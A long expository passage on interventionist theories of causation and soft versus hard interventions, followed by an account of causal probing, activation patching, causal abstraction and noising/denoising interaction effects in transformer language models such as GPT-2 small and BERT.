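Allowing soft interventions on x wouldn't be enough, because none of them reveals the arrow in T while aspirin is clamped. The definition would have to allow soft interventions on other variables, such as aspirin, and it's hard to see how to write such a definition. Woodward's idea is to change the cause and see whether the effect changes. But the soft intervention on aspirin changes recovery in both models, because aspirin promotes recovery in both. The probability that x = y = z = 1 rises from 0.2432 to 0.24928 in C and to 0.24856 in T.

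The arrow from x to z therefore appears only as a smaller rise than we would see without it. A definition based on this seems to need the phrase "than if x had no direct effect on z", which contains the notion being defined. Woodward defends his own definition on the grounds that its circularity involves only other pairs of variables, but that defence wouldn't work here because the phrase is about x and z themselves.

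Eberhardt worries more about carrying out the intervention, because the experimenter would have to know enough to target treated carriers specifically. Allowing soft interventions would extend the definition to more of the causes that are detectable in principle, but would tie it less closely to experiments that people know how to perform.

Hard interventions require causal knowledge too. A researcher who uses an antidepressant to test whether depression causes insomnia must already know whether the drug itself makes people sleepy. Baumgartner and Drouet argue in *Identifying intervention variables* that nobody could recognise an intervention, hard or soft, from Woodward's definitions alone. To show that a coin determines who gets a drug, we would have to intervene on the coin. To show that we had done so, we would have to intervene on whatever we used to control the coin, and so on without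 end.

We know that coin tosses work, so Baumgartner and Drouet conclude that this knowledge must have another source. For example, a theory that defines causes by probabilities could rely on the facts that the toss precedes the treatment, that the two are correlated, and that no other variable accounts for the correlation. Hard interventions therefore need outside knowledge too, but soft interventions can need more of it, as the one in T does.

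### When two soft interventions are the same

To ask whether an intervention would distinguish T from C, we have to imagine performing the same intervention in both. This is easy with hard interventions, which set the target to the same value, or draw it from the same distribution, whatever the target's causes are. With soft interventions it can be impossible, and Eberhardt uses interventions on z to show why.

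For young carriers on aspirin, T has two parameters for the chance of recovery, 0.65 with the drug and 0.80 without it. C has only one, 0.80, because in C the drug doesn't act directly on recovery. That parameter gives the chance of recovery both with and without the drug, so one chance can't change without the other.

Suppose a nurse gives extra care to the treated patients in this group. In T, this could raise 0.65 to 0.70 and leave 0.80 unchanged, which is a soft intervention on recovery. In C, the same care would make recovery depend directly on the drug, adding an arrow to the graph, which a soft intervention can't do.

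We might instead call two soft interventions the same if they give their target the same overall distribution. The nurse's work in T raises the recovery rate by 5 percentage points for 7.68% of all patients, or by 0.384 points overall. In C, raising the chance of recovery from 0.80 to 0.84 for all young carriers on aspirin, who make up 9.6% of patients, also raises the overall rate by 0.384 points. But the first intervention helps only treated patients, while the second helps treated and untreated patients equally. Eberhardt suggests that this criterion may be too strict in general, but here it seems too lenient, because it counts these two interventions as the same.

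Another possibility is to go by what the experimenter does. "Add $5,000 to each person's income" describes an action without mentioning any causal structure. But some people might respond to the money by working fewer hours, and how many do so depends on what determines people's incomes. The same action can therefore change the distribution of income differently in two models.

None of this affects the soft intervention on aspirin that separates T from C, because aspirin responds to its causes in the same way in both models. Eberhardt considers it one of the least controversial soft interventions for that reason. But a general definition would have to cover harder cases. When two routes from x to z cancel and y is unobserved, a soft intervention on x can't reveal the connection. The experimenter would have to intervene on z, whose parameters differ between the model with the arrows and the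 model without them.

### Which actions count as interventions

The gap between actions and interventions causes trouble even when there is only one model. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, treat the actions that people perform and the interventions in a model as separate things, and ask which actions correspond to which interventions. The natural answer is that an action counts as an intervention on certain variables if it

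- gives those variables the distribution that the intervention specifies, given their parents,
- leaves every other variable's dependence on its parents as the model describes it, and
- creates no dependences that the graph rules out.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this answer is circular. Suppose someone believes that barometer readings cause air pressure. If we push the needle down by hand and the pressure stays the same, they can reply that we didn't intervene on the needle alone, because we must also have changed how the pressure responds to it. This excuse is always available under the natural answer, because an action counts as an intervention on the needle only if it has exactly the result that the model predicts. No action can therefore refute a model that fits the passive data.

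They also prove that the circularity is hard to avoid. Four conditions on the correspondence all seem reasonable:

- If an action has the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller has in mind.
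- An action that creates dependences ruled out by the graph doesn't count as an intervention.

Any correspondence that meets all four conditions is the circular one, so anyone who wants a testable model has to give up at least one condition. For example, we could presume that each action targets a single variable. The believer could then no longer say that pushing the needle intervened on two variables, and the unchanged pressure would refute the model. Or we could count only hard interventions, and reject a model if an action has a result that no hard intervention in the model could explain.

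Jørgensen and colleagues warn that explaining such results by soft interventions may lead back to circularity, since a complicated enough soft intervention could explain any result. This could easily happen in the dispute over T and C. If a scientist presents the figure of 0.24856 as evidence for the arrow, a defender of the chain can say that the scientist's intervention also changed how aspirin depends on a second gene.

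This seems a good reason to treat soft interventions as evidence rather than make them part of the definition. The drug in T would still not be a direct cause relative to the three observed variables, but a surprising result from a soft intervention would give researchers a reason to look for a larger set of variables relative to which it is one. Eberhardt thinks Woodward's definition is among the least problematic definitions of a cause, and accepts that most concepts have counterexamples in borderline cases.

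### Interventions that depend on one another

Woodward's conditions for an intervention may need changing even if his definition of a direct cause does not. The conditions require the interventions in an experiment to be independent of one another, but Friend (2021) argues in *Intervening on time derivatives* that good experiments sometimes break this rule.

One example is a roadside device whose warning depends on an approaching car's speed divided by its distance. To test the effect of speed, a driver could approach at 20 metres per second and then at 30, with the device taking its reading five seconds after each start. The car would travel 100 metres before the first reading and 150 before the second, so its distance from the device would change along with its speed. The driver can prevent this by starting the second run 50 metres further back.

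The starting point now depends on the speed, and the speed still affects where the car ends up, so the driver's adjustments don't stop other causes from affecting the car's position. The adjustments don't count as interventions under Woodward's conditions, yet the comparison isolates the effect of speed.

Never including speed and position in the same model would lead us to misidentify some causes. An ordinary speed gun, for example, responds to speed, not position. Pressing harder on the accelerator changes both the car's position and the gun's reading, so a model that left out speed would wrongly make position a cause of the reading.

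Friend proposes judging the interventions in an experiment as a set. They may depend on one another, as long as the variable under test is the only target that changes. This also covers an example that Woodward and Pearl discuss, in which a doctor injects a baby in an incubator with vitamin E. Opening the incubator lets out oxygen, which affects the baby's health separately. A colleague could offset this by raising the oxygen level in the room at the same moment, but the two would have to coordinate, which Woodward's conditions forbid. The colleague would also need to know how much oxygen to add, because any error would look like an effect of the vitamin.

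Friend doubts that the proposal helps when one variable completely determines another. If the state of the brain determines the state of the mind, for example, nobody could change the mental state while holding the brain state fixed. The proposal also doesn't help with T. No matter how the experimenter coordinates the drug with the aspirin, her choices remain independent of age and the gene, and each combination of drug and aspirin gives the same recovery rate in T as in C.

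## Probing and intervening on a neural network's activations

In model T, the experimenter couldn't find the drug's direct effect because nobody had recorded the patients' ages and genes. Researchers who study a neural network can measure and change much more. A network is a long calculation, and they can read any number in it, replace that number, and rerun the calculation from there.

Most of these experiments concern *transformers*, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). A series of *layers* then updates these vectors. Researchers call the vector at each position the *residual stream*. Each layer's components take it as input and add their outputs to it, so it is a running total.

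A typical layer has several *attention heads* and one *MLP* (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions by adding up what it finds at other positions, with weights that depend on the text. An MLP is a small network of artificial neurons that works on one position at a time. For each position,

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP

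After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token, and then turns the logits into probabilities. If the text is "The Colosseum is in", attention heads have to carry information about the Colosseum to the position of "in" before the model can give "Rome" a high logit.

An *activation* can be the output of an attention head, an MLP or a single neuron, or the residual stream at one layer and position. In a causal graph of the network, the input text is the first cause, the activations are the variables, and the arrows run from earlier layers to later ones. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides methods for studying activations into those that only observe them and those that change them.

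### What a probe shows

A *probe* is a classifier trained to read a property of the text from the activations. For example, it might read from the activations for "The cats run across the yard" that the subject is plural. But the probe's success doesn't establish that plurality leads the model to predict "run" instead of "runs", as *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar et al., 2026) points out.

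An activation can predict a network's output without causing it, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. The input text influences both the activation and the output through many routes, so the two can vary together even if no later component uses the information that the probe reads from the activation.

A probe can also succeed by memorising words. Researchers check for this with *control tasks*, which give each word a random label (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026). If a probe learns the random labels as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. Using a more powerful probe does not help either. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) notes that an arbitrarily powerful probe would measure all the information the activation carries about the property. The text itself carries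 at least as much, so by that standard no layer could improve on the raw words.

A probe for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural may also partly detect the number of the noun nearest the verb, because the two nouns agree in number in most ordinary sentences. They differ in sentences that begin with phrases like "the boy with the keys". In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in the probes they used for checking by training them on sentences in which the numbers of the two nouns were independent.

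### Erasing a property and watching the output

In *causal probing*, a researcher edits an activation to remove or change a property, lets the network finish its calculation, and compares the new output with the old one. Yanai Elazar and colleagues published an influential version, *amnesic probing*, in 2021. They erased a property and measured how much worse the model performed. The usual method of erasure was iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

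1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along the direction that the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat.

Each round of INLP removes a direction that may also carry other information, so INLP should be compared with removing the same number of random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that in two cases out of three, removing random directions hurt performance more than INLP did. A drop in performance after INLP may therefore show only that the model does worse with less information.

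This didn't happen with two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. For a property with two values, mean projection removes only the direction between the average activations for the two values. LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents every linear probe from detecting the property. When the researchers restored the correct value of the erased property, performance recovered better with either method than with INLP, which suggests that these methods had removed less of the other information.

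Intervening on activations can refute a hypothesis that a probe seems to support. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a model that did worse than chance when choosing between names. A linear probe could read whether a name had already appeared from one direction in the model's activations, and this direction may have caused the bad choices. If it had, removing it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290. Subtracting four times the component, which reverses it and triples its size, lowered accuracy to 0.230. Removing random directions made almost no difference. The direction therefore affected the model's choices but did not cause its below-chance accuracy.

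### How well the edits work

An edit might leave some of the property behind, or damage something else. Canby and colleagues measured both problems in BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. In sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", they edited the subject's number at the blank and then applied separate *validation probes*. *Completeness* is 1 if the validation probe gives the intended result. *Selectivity* is 1 if the edit doesn't change what a probe reads about another property, here the number of the noun just before the blank. *Reliability* combines the two scores, C and S:

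R = 2CS / (C + S)

This is low if either score is low, so a method can't do well by changing nothing. In the last layer, four of the methods scored as follows:

| Method | What it does to the activation | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves it to the other side of linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
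| INLP | Removes one direction after another | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes a subspace chosen to defeat linear probes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Before any edit, BERT preferred the correct verb form in 98.62% of sentences. After AlterRep reversed the grammatical number encoded in its activations, BERT almost never did, as we would expect if the model uses that information. In layers 1 to 9, nonlinear methods such as FGSM were the most reliable.

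Canby and colleagues conclude that removing a property may not be an effective way to do causal probing. They suggest that the trouble lies in the idea of removal. We can change "boy" to "boys", but English has no noun without a number. ("Sheep" comes close, since "the sheep" leaves the number open.)

The low scores for removal are hard to interpret, however. The completeness of a removal is the average of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probability that the validation probe gives to "plural". A score of 0.33 means that the probe still gives, on average, about 83% to either "singular" or "plural". But a removal would get the same score if the activations no longer distinguished singular from plural and the probe gave 83% to "plural" for all of them. The researchers trained the validation probes only on unedited activations, and they accept that the probes may work poorly on activations after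 removal.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends training a new probe on the edited activations, because an old probe can miss information that is present or detect information that is not. If two neurons both encode whether the subject is singular or plural, and the probe uses only the first, removing what the probe detects leaves the second unchanged. Erasing a whole subspace prevented every linear probe fitted for the paper from recovering the information, and the models did depend on what the probes had detected. But in every pretrained model tested, the layer where a probe was most accurate was not the layer where deleting its direction did the most damage.

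RLACE also looks better than INLP when judged only by what probes can still detect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studies probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, with 0.5 as the score for guessing and 1 as a perfect score. RLACE lowered the score to about 0.5 in all five models, including a Llama model that started at 0.94. In the same Llama model, the score was still 0.73 after 32 rounds of INLP.

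A new probe can sometimes read information that the network can't use. Suppose an edit halves one coordinate of an activation. A new probe can double its weight on that coordinate and read a property from the activation as well as before. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) derives this result for a class of edits that shrink coordinates without deleting them. The network's later layers have fixed weights and can't compensate, so the edit may change the output without removing any information.

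Conversely, removing a probe's direction can leave the model's behaviour largely unchanged. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a probe that detected memorised text in a small model, Pythia-70M. Projecting out the probe's direction at one layer lowered the signal there from 0.643 to 0.161, but the signal partly recovered two layers later, and the model still recited the text. The probability of each memorised token fell by at most about 11% on average. The model could evidently recite the text without that direction at that layer, although later layers may have rebuilt something similar from the remaining activations.

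Khorasani and colleagues make the edit without a probe. To change "is" to "are" in "The key ___ on the table", they move the activation in the direction that most increases the logit of "are" relative to that of "is". They report that this works more reliably than earlier methods on two sets of tests. But the direction is chosen to favour "are". In the last layer, it is the difference between the output weights of the two words, so the edit would work even in a network that had no representation of number. Its success therefore seems better evidence of how to control the output than of what the network uses to produce it.

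### Hard and soft interventions on activations

The edits that researchers use differ in how much of an activation's dependence on the text they preserve. A small network with a residual stream is enough to compare them. The input x is a number, component A adds three times that number, and component B removes half of the total so far:

- a = 3x
- b = −(x + a)/2
- output = x + a + b

With x = 2, a is 6, b is −4 and the output is 4. The table shows some interventions on a:

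| Intervention | New rule for a | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = 2 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3x | 2 | 4 | |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Hard, fixed value |
| Mean ablation, over x = 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 4 | Hard, fixed value |
| Resampling, from x = 1, 2, 3 | 3, 6 or 9 at random | 2, 3.5 or 5 | 2.5, 4 or 5.5 | Hard, randomised |
| Interchange, from x = 4 | 12 | 6.5 | 7 | Hard, value from another input |
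| Steering by 4 | 3x + 4 | 4 | 6 | Soft, a shift |

*Ablation* replaces an activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or the activation's mean. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. In the table, mean ablation has no effect at x = 2, where a already has its mean value. An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, runs the network on a *base* input but replaces an activation with the value it takes on a chosen *source* input. *Steering* adds a fixed vector to an activation.

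A soft intervention is indistinguishable from a hard one on a single input. With x = 2, steering by 4 changes a from 6 to 10, and clamping a at 10 does the same. The difference appears only across several inputs, because a steered activation still varies with the input, while a clamped one stays fixed.

For the same reason, some procedures that look like hard interventions in each run are soft interventions over a whole dataset. Researchers often pair each base prompt with a source that differs in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in". The inserted activation then still depends on whatever the two prompts share. *Causal scrubbing* deliberately preserves this kind of dependence by drawing a random source from the inputs that agree with the base on a property. The inserted activation then depends on that property but on nothing else in the base.

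Adding random noise to the vectors of the input tokens is also a soft intervention, since the original values still contribute. This probably explains a weakness that Heimersheim and Nanda mention: if the noise is slightly too weak, the model can still produce the correct answer.

Erasing a subspace preserves the rest of an activation. Suppose that two neurons have the values 3 and 1, and that we erase the direction in which both rise equally. This subtracts their average from each and leaves 1 and −1. The two values now add up to zero for every input. The intervention is soft for the activation as a whole, because the difference between the neurons still depends on the input. It is hard for the erased coordinate, which is fixed at zero. *Feature clamping* is also a hard intervention on a feature that leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, but it can fix the feature's coordinate at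 any chosen value.

### Interventions that change the old rule

The theory of causal abstraction developed by Geiger and colleagues makes these distinctions exact. A causal model in this theory has variables, their possible values, and a *mechanism* for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the others. The theory leaves out probability because it treats networks as deterministic. It defines three kinds of change to a mechanism, which our small network can illustrate:

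- A *hard intervention* replaces the mechanism with a constant, such as a = 12.
- A *soft intervention* replaces it with another function, such as a = 3x + 4.
- An *interventional* is a rule for turning the old mechanism into a new one, such as "add 4 to whatever the mechanism gives".

Hard interventions are defined here as a type of soft intervention, and soft interventions as a type of interventional. Eberhardt and Scheines instead require a soft intervention to leave a variable's usual causes some influence over it.

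Steering is most naturally an interventional, meaning an operation that modifies whatever mechanism is already there. If component A computed 5x instead of 3x, adding 4 would give 5x + 4, whereas the soft intervention in the list would still install 3x + 4. Treating steering this way helps in deciding when two soft interventions are the same, since "add this vector" means the same thing in any network with the same variables. Unlike people who receive extra income, component A can't respond to an addition made to its own output.

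Hard interventions have two properties that interventionals don't always have. A second hard intervention on a variable overrides the first, so if we clamp a at 12 and then at 7, it ends up at 7. By contrast, steering a by 4 twice raises it by 8. Hard interventions on different variables can also be made in any order. Geiger and colleagues use these two properties to decide when parts of an activation can count as separate variables. For example, setting the tens digit of 3,482 to 7 and the hundreds digit to 0 gives 3,072 in either order, and setting the tens digit again overrides the first change. We can therefore treat each digit as a separate variable, although all four belong to one number.

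Directions in an activation can be edited in any order, like the digits of a number, if they are at right angles. Otherwise the order can matter. If the two neurons again have values 3 and 1, setting the first to zero and then erasing the direction in which both rise equally gives −0.5 and 0.5. Doing the same edits in the opposite order gives 0 and −1.

A *sparse autoencoder* learns to translate an activation into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and back again. Because there are more features than neurons, their directions can't all be at right angles, and changing one feature may disturb others. This makes it harder to treat the features as separate variables. Single neurons aren't a good alternative, because one neuron often helps represent several unrelated concepts.

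*Distributed alignment search* finds directions by intervening instead of by training a probe. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might implement. In one example, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree.

The base input is (triangle, triangle) and (triangle, square). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In the source input, (square, triangle) and (triangle, triangle), the first pair doesn't match. If we insert that result into the algorithm's run on the base input, neither pair counts as matching, and the answer becomes "true".

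The search then looks for where the network stores its result for the first pair. It rotates the coordinates of an activation, replaces some of the new coordinates with their values from the source run, and checks whether the network also outputs "true". It adjusts the rotation so that the network's output matches the algorithm's as often as possible over many pairs of inputs. The proportion of swaps on which the outputs match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

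Three shapes give 81 inputs, and therefore 6,561 combinations of base and source for each of the two intermediate results. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that agrees with the algorithm on all of them. They also report that distributed alignment search can find a suitable rotation in a network trained on the task, even though the algorithm isn't apparent from its weights. Such a result shows more than a successful ablation, which can show that a network uses a concept but not how it uses it.

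### Holding the rest of the network fixed

In a typical patching experiment, a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation with the saved value, and sees how the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" change. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this to zeroing the activation, which would also destroy anything it carried about the language of the prompt or the fact that it concerns a place. (Whether she patches the corrupted run into the clean one or the reverse also matters.)

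The later layers recompute after the patch, so the experiment measures a total effect. In the small network, patching a = 12 into the run with x = 2 raises the output from 4 to 7, a total effect of 3. The patch adds 6 to the stream, but component B then subtracts 3 more than before. To isolate the direct effect, we freeze b at −4, its value in the unpatched run. The output is then 2 + 12 − 4 = 10, so the direct effect is 6.

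*Path patching* extends this to the connection between any two components. The researcher chooses a sender, a receiver and the components to freeze:

1. Run the network on the base and source inputs, and save the activations.
2. Run the base input with the sender at its source value and the frozen components at their base values, and record what the receiver computes.
3. Run the base input again with only the receiver set to the recorded value.

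If A is the sender and B the receiver, step 2 gives b = −(2 + 12)/2 = −7. In step 3, a is back at 6 and the output is 2 + 6 − 7 = 1. The effect through B is therefore −3, and adding the direct effect of 6 gives the total effect of 3. In a nonlinear network, the two effects may not sum to the total. Some experiments freeze no components, so the sender can also influence the receiver through the components between them.

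Heimersheim and Nanda describe two circuits that ordinary patching can't tell apart. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B takes input from A and boosts or cancels the signal. Path patching finds a direct connection from A to the output only in the second circuit.

Freezing b at its unpatched value gives Pearl's natural direct effect. This is much easier to measure in a network than in a drug trial, because a researcher can run the network on the same input as often as she likes. She can also freeze b at any other value and measure the controlled direct effect at that value, which could matter if A acts only in some contexts.

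As in Woodward's definition, whether an effect is direct depends on the set of variables. Relative to x, a, b and the output, component A affects the output directly. If we add the residual stream just after A to the set, A no longer has a direct effect on the output, because all of its influence passes through the stream and clamping the stream would block it. Researchers who want to know which components affect each other therefore have to leave the stream out of the set and treat it as a sum of the components' outputs.

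### What can still be hidden

Geiger and colleagues note that researchers can measure and change every part of a neural network with perfect precision, which they can't do with the weather, brains or economies. If the variables include the text and every activation, no latent confounder remains. The text is a common cause of all the activations, but the researcher knows it and can hold it fixed.

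If model T were a network, she could record u and v in every run and would soon see that the direct effect of x depends on them. She would also need far fewer observations than the doctors, because two runs of a deterministic network give the exact effect of an intervention for one input. She would need a larger sample only to learn how far the result applies to other inputs.

But a graph of every activation would be far too large for anyone to understand, so researchers choose a smaller set of variables, which can bring hidden causes back. For example, a sparse autoencoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly, and whatever its features miss at layer 5 might influence both a feature at layer 8 and the output. This remainder is a latent confounder for someone who looks only at features and averages over many texts.

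Clamping the feature at layer 8 would remove the confounding, but the feature's effect could still vary with the remainder and average to zero, as in model T. Unlike the doctors, the researcher can calculate the remainder and compare texts where it differs.

Choosing directions as variables can also leave causes out. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that networks represent concepts as directions or flat subspaces. If a network represents a concept in a more complicated way, a linear method may remove only part of it. The success of nonlinear edits in BERT's earlier layers gives some reason to think this may happen. Geiger and colleagues prefer not to assume the hypothesis in their theory, and treat any way of dividing a network into features as a claim to test by experiment.

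Even a variable that captures the right concept can divide its values badly. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If an experimenter's only variable is whether the target is crimson, the effect of changing it to "not crimson" depends on the colour she uses instead. The bird will still peck at a scarlet target but not at a green one. A network feature that represents too narrow a concept would cause the same problem, because switching it off doesn't determine what replaces it.

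## Interaction effects in activation patching

When a researcher patches one component of a network, the components that the patch doesn't affect keep their values from that run. The patch therefore tests the component in only one context, just as filling a car's tank tests the effect of petrol only with the battery in its current state. Either of the two prompts in a patching experiment can supply the context, and the choice can determine whether the component seems to matter.

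### Noising and denoising

Much of the evidence comes from the indirect object task. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" when given the *clean* prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers score the model by its *margin*, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A common *corrupted* prompt has the same wording but three different names, so no name appears twice.

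*Noising* tests whether a component's clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The researcher replaces it in the clean run with the activation from the corrupted run and checks whether the margin falls. *Denoising* tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The researcher copies it into the corrupted run and checks whether the margin recovers.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these tests are not mirror images. Suppose that a component C computes A AND B. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If C computes A OR B, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising A alone does nothing because B is still clean. (Their paragraph on the OR gate swaps the words "noising" and "denoising" at one point, but the argument is clear.)

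They also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words matter. Of these four, only the neuron restores the answer when denoised, because its clean activation already includes the information the head copied. Denoising can therefore miss the earlier steps of a chain.

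### Pure effects and interactions

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly how the two tests differ. Let a now stand for the clean prompt, a′ for the corrupted one, and M for the component under test. M(a) is the component's activation on the clean prompt, and Y(a′, M(a)) is the output of the corrupted run with that activation patched in. The rest of the network carries information around M, mainly through the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer. The paper calls this the *bypass*.

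Denoising gives the *pure indirect effect*:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Noising gives the *natural indirect effect*:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The difference between them is the *interaction effect*:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

(Names vary here. Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that this paper calls pure.)

To see what INT picks up, let M and the bypass both be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let the output combine them in one of four ways:

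| Output | Both clean | Only M clean | Only bypass clean | Both corrupted | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The XOR component helps in one test and harms in the other. In practice a researcher would probably never study it, because the two prompts give the same output and she would see nothing to explain.

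These four runs form a 2×2 factorial experiment, and INT is its interaction effect. PIE and NIE both measure the effect of M, with the bypass clamped at its corrupted value for PIE and at its clean value for NIE.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers took noising to measure the effect through the component alone, when it also includes INT. Their algebra is right, but the word "pure" may suggest that PIE is the component's real effect. A component in an AND gate has a PIE of zero because the corrupted run lacks the other input the gate needs. The corrupted run is no more fundamental than the clean run, where that input is present. It seems better to treat PIE and NIE as two controlled effects and report both.

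### What makes the interaction large or small

INT is zero when later layers only add the contributions of M and its bypass, as in the small linear network in the previous section. In a real network, later layers apply nonlinear functions to the total.

Suppose that M and its bypass each add 1 to the residual stream on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that later layers square the total. The output is 4 when both have their clean values, 1 when only one does and 0 when neither does, so NIE is 3, PIE is 1 and INT is 2. If the corrupted prompt is closer to the clean one, so that M and the bypass each add 0.5 on it, NIE falls to 1.75 and PIE rises to 1.25. Halving both distances therefore cuts INT to a quarter, from 2 to 0.5.

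The general formula has the same form. Let δ_M and δ_B be the changes in M and in the bypass between the two prompts, and let Ψ give the output as a function of the stream that M writes to. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. The proof treats NIE and PIE as the change in the output as M moves from its corrupted value to its clean one, at two different values of the bypass. The difference between these changes is the second derivative in the two directions, added up over the parallelogram. It follows that

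|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

In the squaring example, the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so INT is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 for the first pair of prompts and 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the second.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this on six heads in GPT-2 small by moving each patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. They also ranked all the attention heads by average NIE and by average PIE on several tasks, and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly:

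| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Intermediate | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | The starting year of an event changes to one ending in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
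| Indirect object | Three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | As above | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

At 0.15, the ranking from noising is almost useless for predicting the ranking from denoising. The two rankings agree closely when the prompts are close, as the bound predicts. The formula doesn't by itself explain the very low figures for the larger GPT-2 models, since it does not include model size.

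Researchers often test their methods on networks built by Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into weights, because they already know how these networks work. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these networks and found INT below 0.00001 for every component and pair of prompts in 99 of them. Tracr stores each of a program's variables in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects usually add. Interactions appear only where an operation combines the patched variable with something else that the corruption changes, for instance by comparing two counts. A method could therefore do very well on most of these networks and still fail on a trained language model.

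### The indirect object circuit

A *circuit* is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Kevin Wang and colleagues described the circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small by removing groups of heads as well as single ones, which makes it a useful check on PIE and NIE. It contains 26 of the model's 144 heads:

- *Duplicate-token*, *previous-token* and *induction* heads detect that "John" has appeared before and where.
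- *S-inhibition* heads pass this information on, which steers later heads away from "John".
- *Name movers* copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.
- *Negative name movers* push against the correct name.
- *Backup name movers* become more important when someone removes the name movers.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 26 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three new names in each corrupted prompt. The table gives some of the results, in units of the margin, with each head's rank among all 144. (L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9.)

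| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

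Ranking by NIE undervalues name movers. L9H9 does more than any other head to restore the answer in a corrupted run, but corrupting it in a clean run reduces the margin by only 0.294. Corrupting L9H6 in a clean run even increases the margin. Four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE. Some of these drops are exaggerated because the ranks depend on the sign of the effect. By absolute size, L9H6 would have the ninth-largest NIE in the circuit.

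Ranking by PIE has the opposite fault. The nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads all make the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 does so by PIE. These heads supply information about a repeated name, and the corrupted prompt has no repeated name. It doesn't contain "Mary" either, so even if a patch makes the later heads attend to the right position, that position holds some other name.

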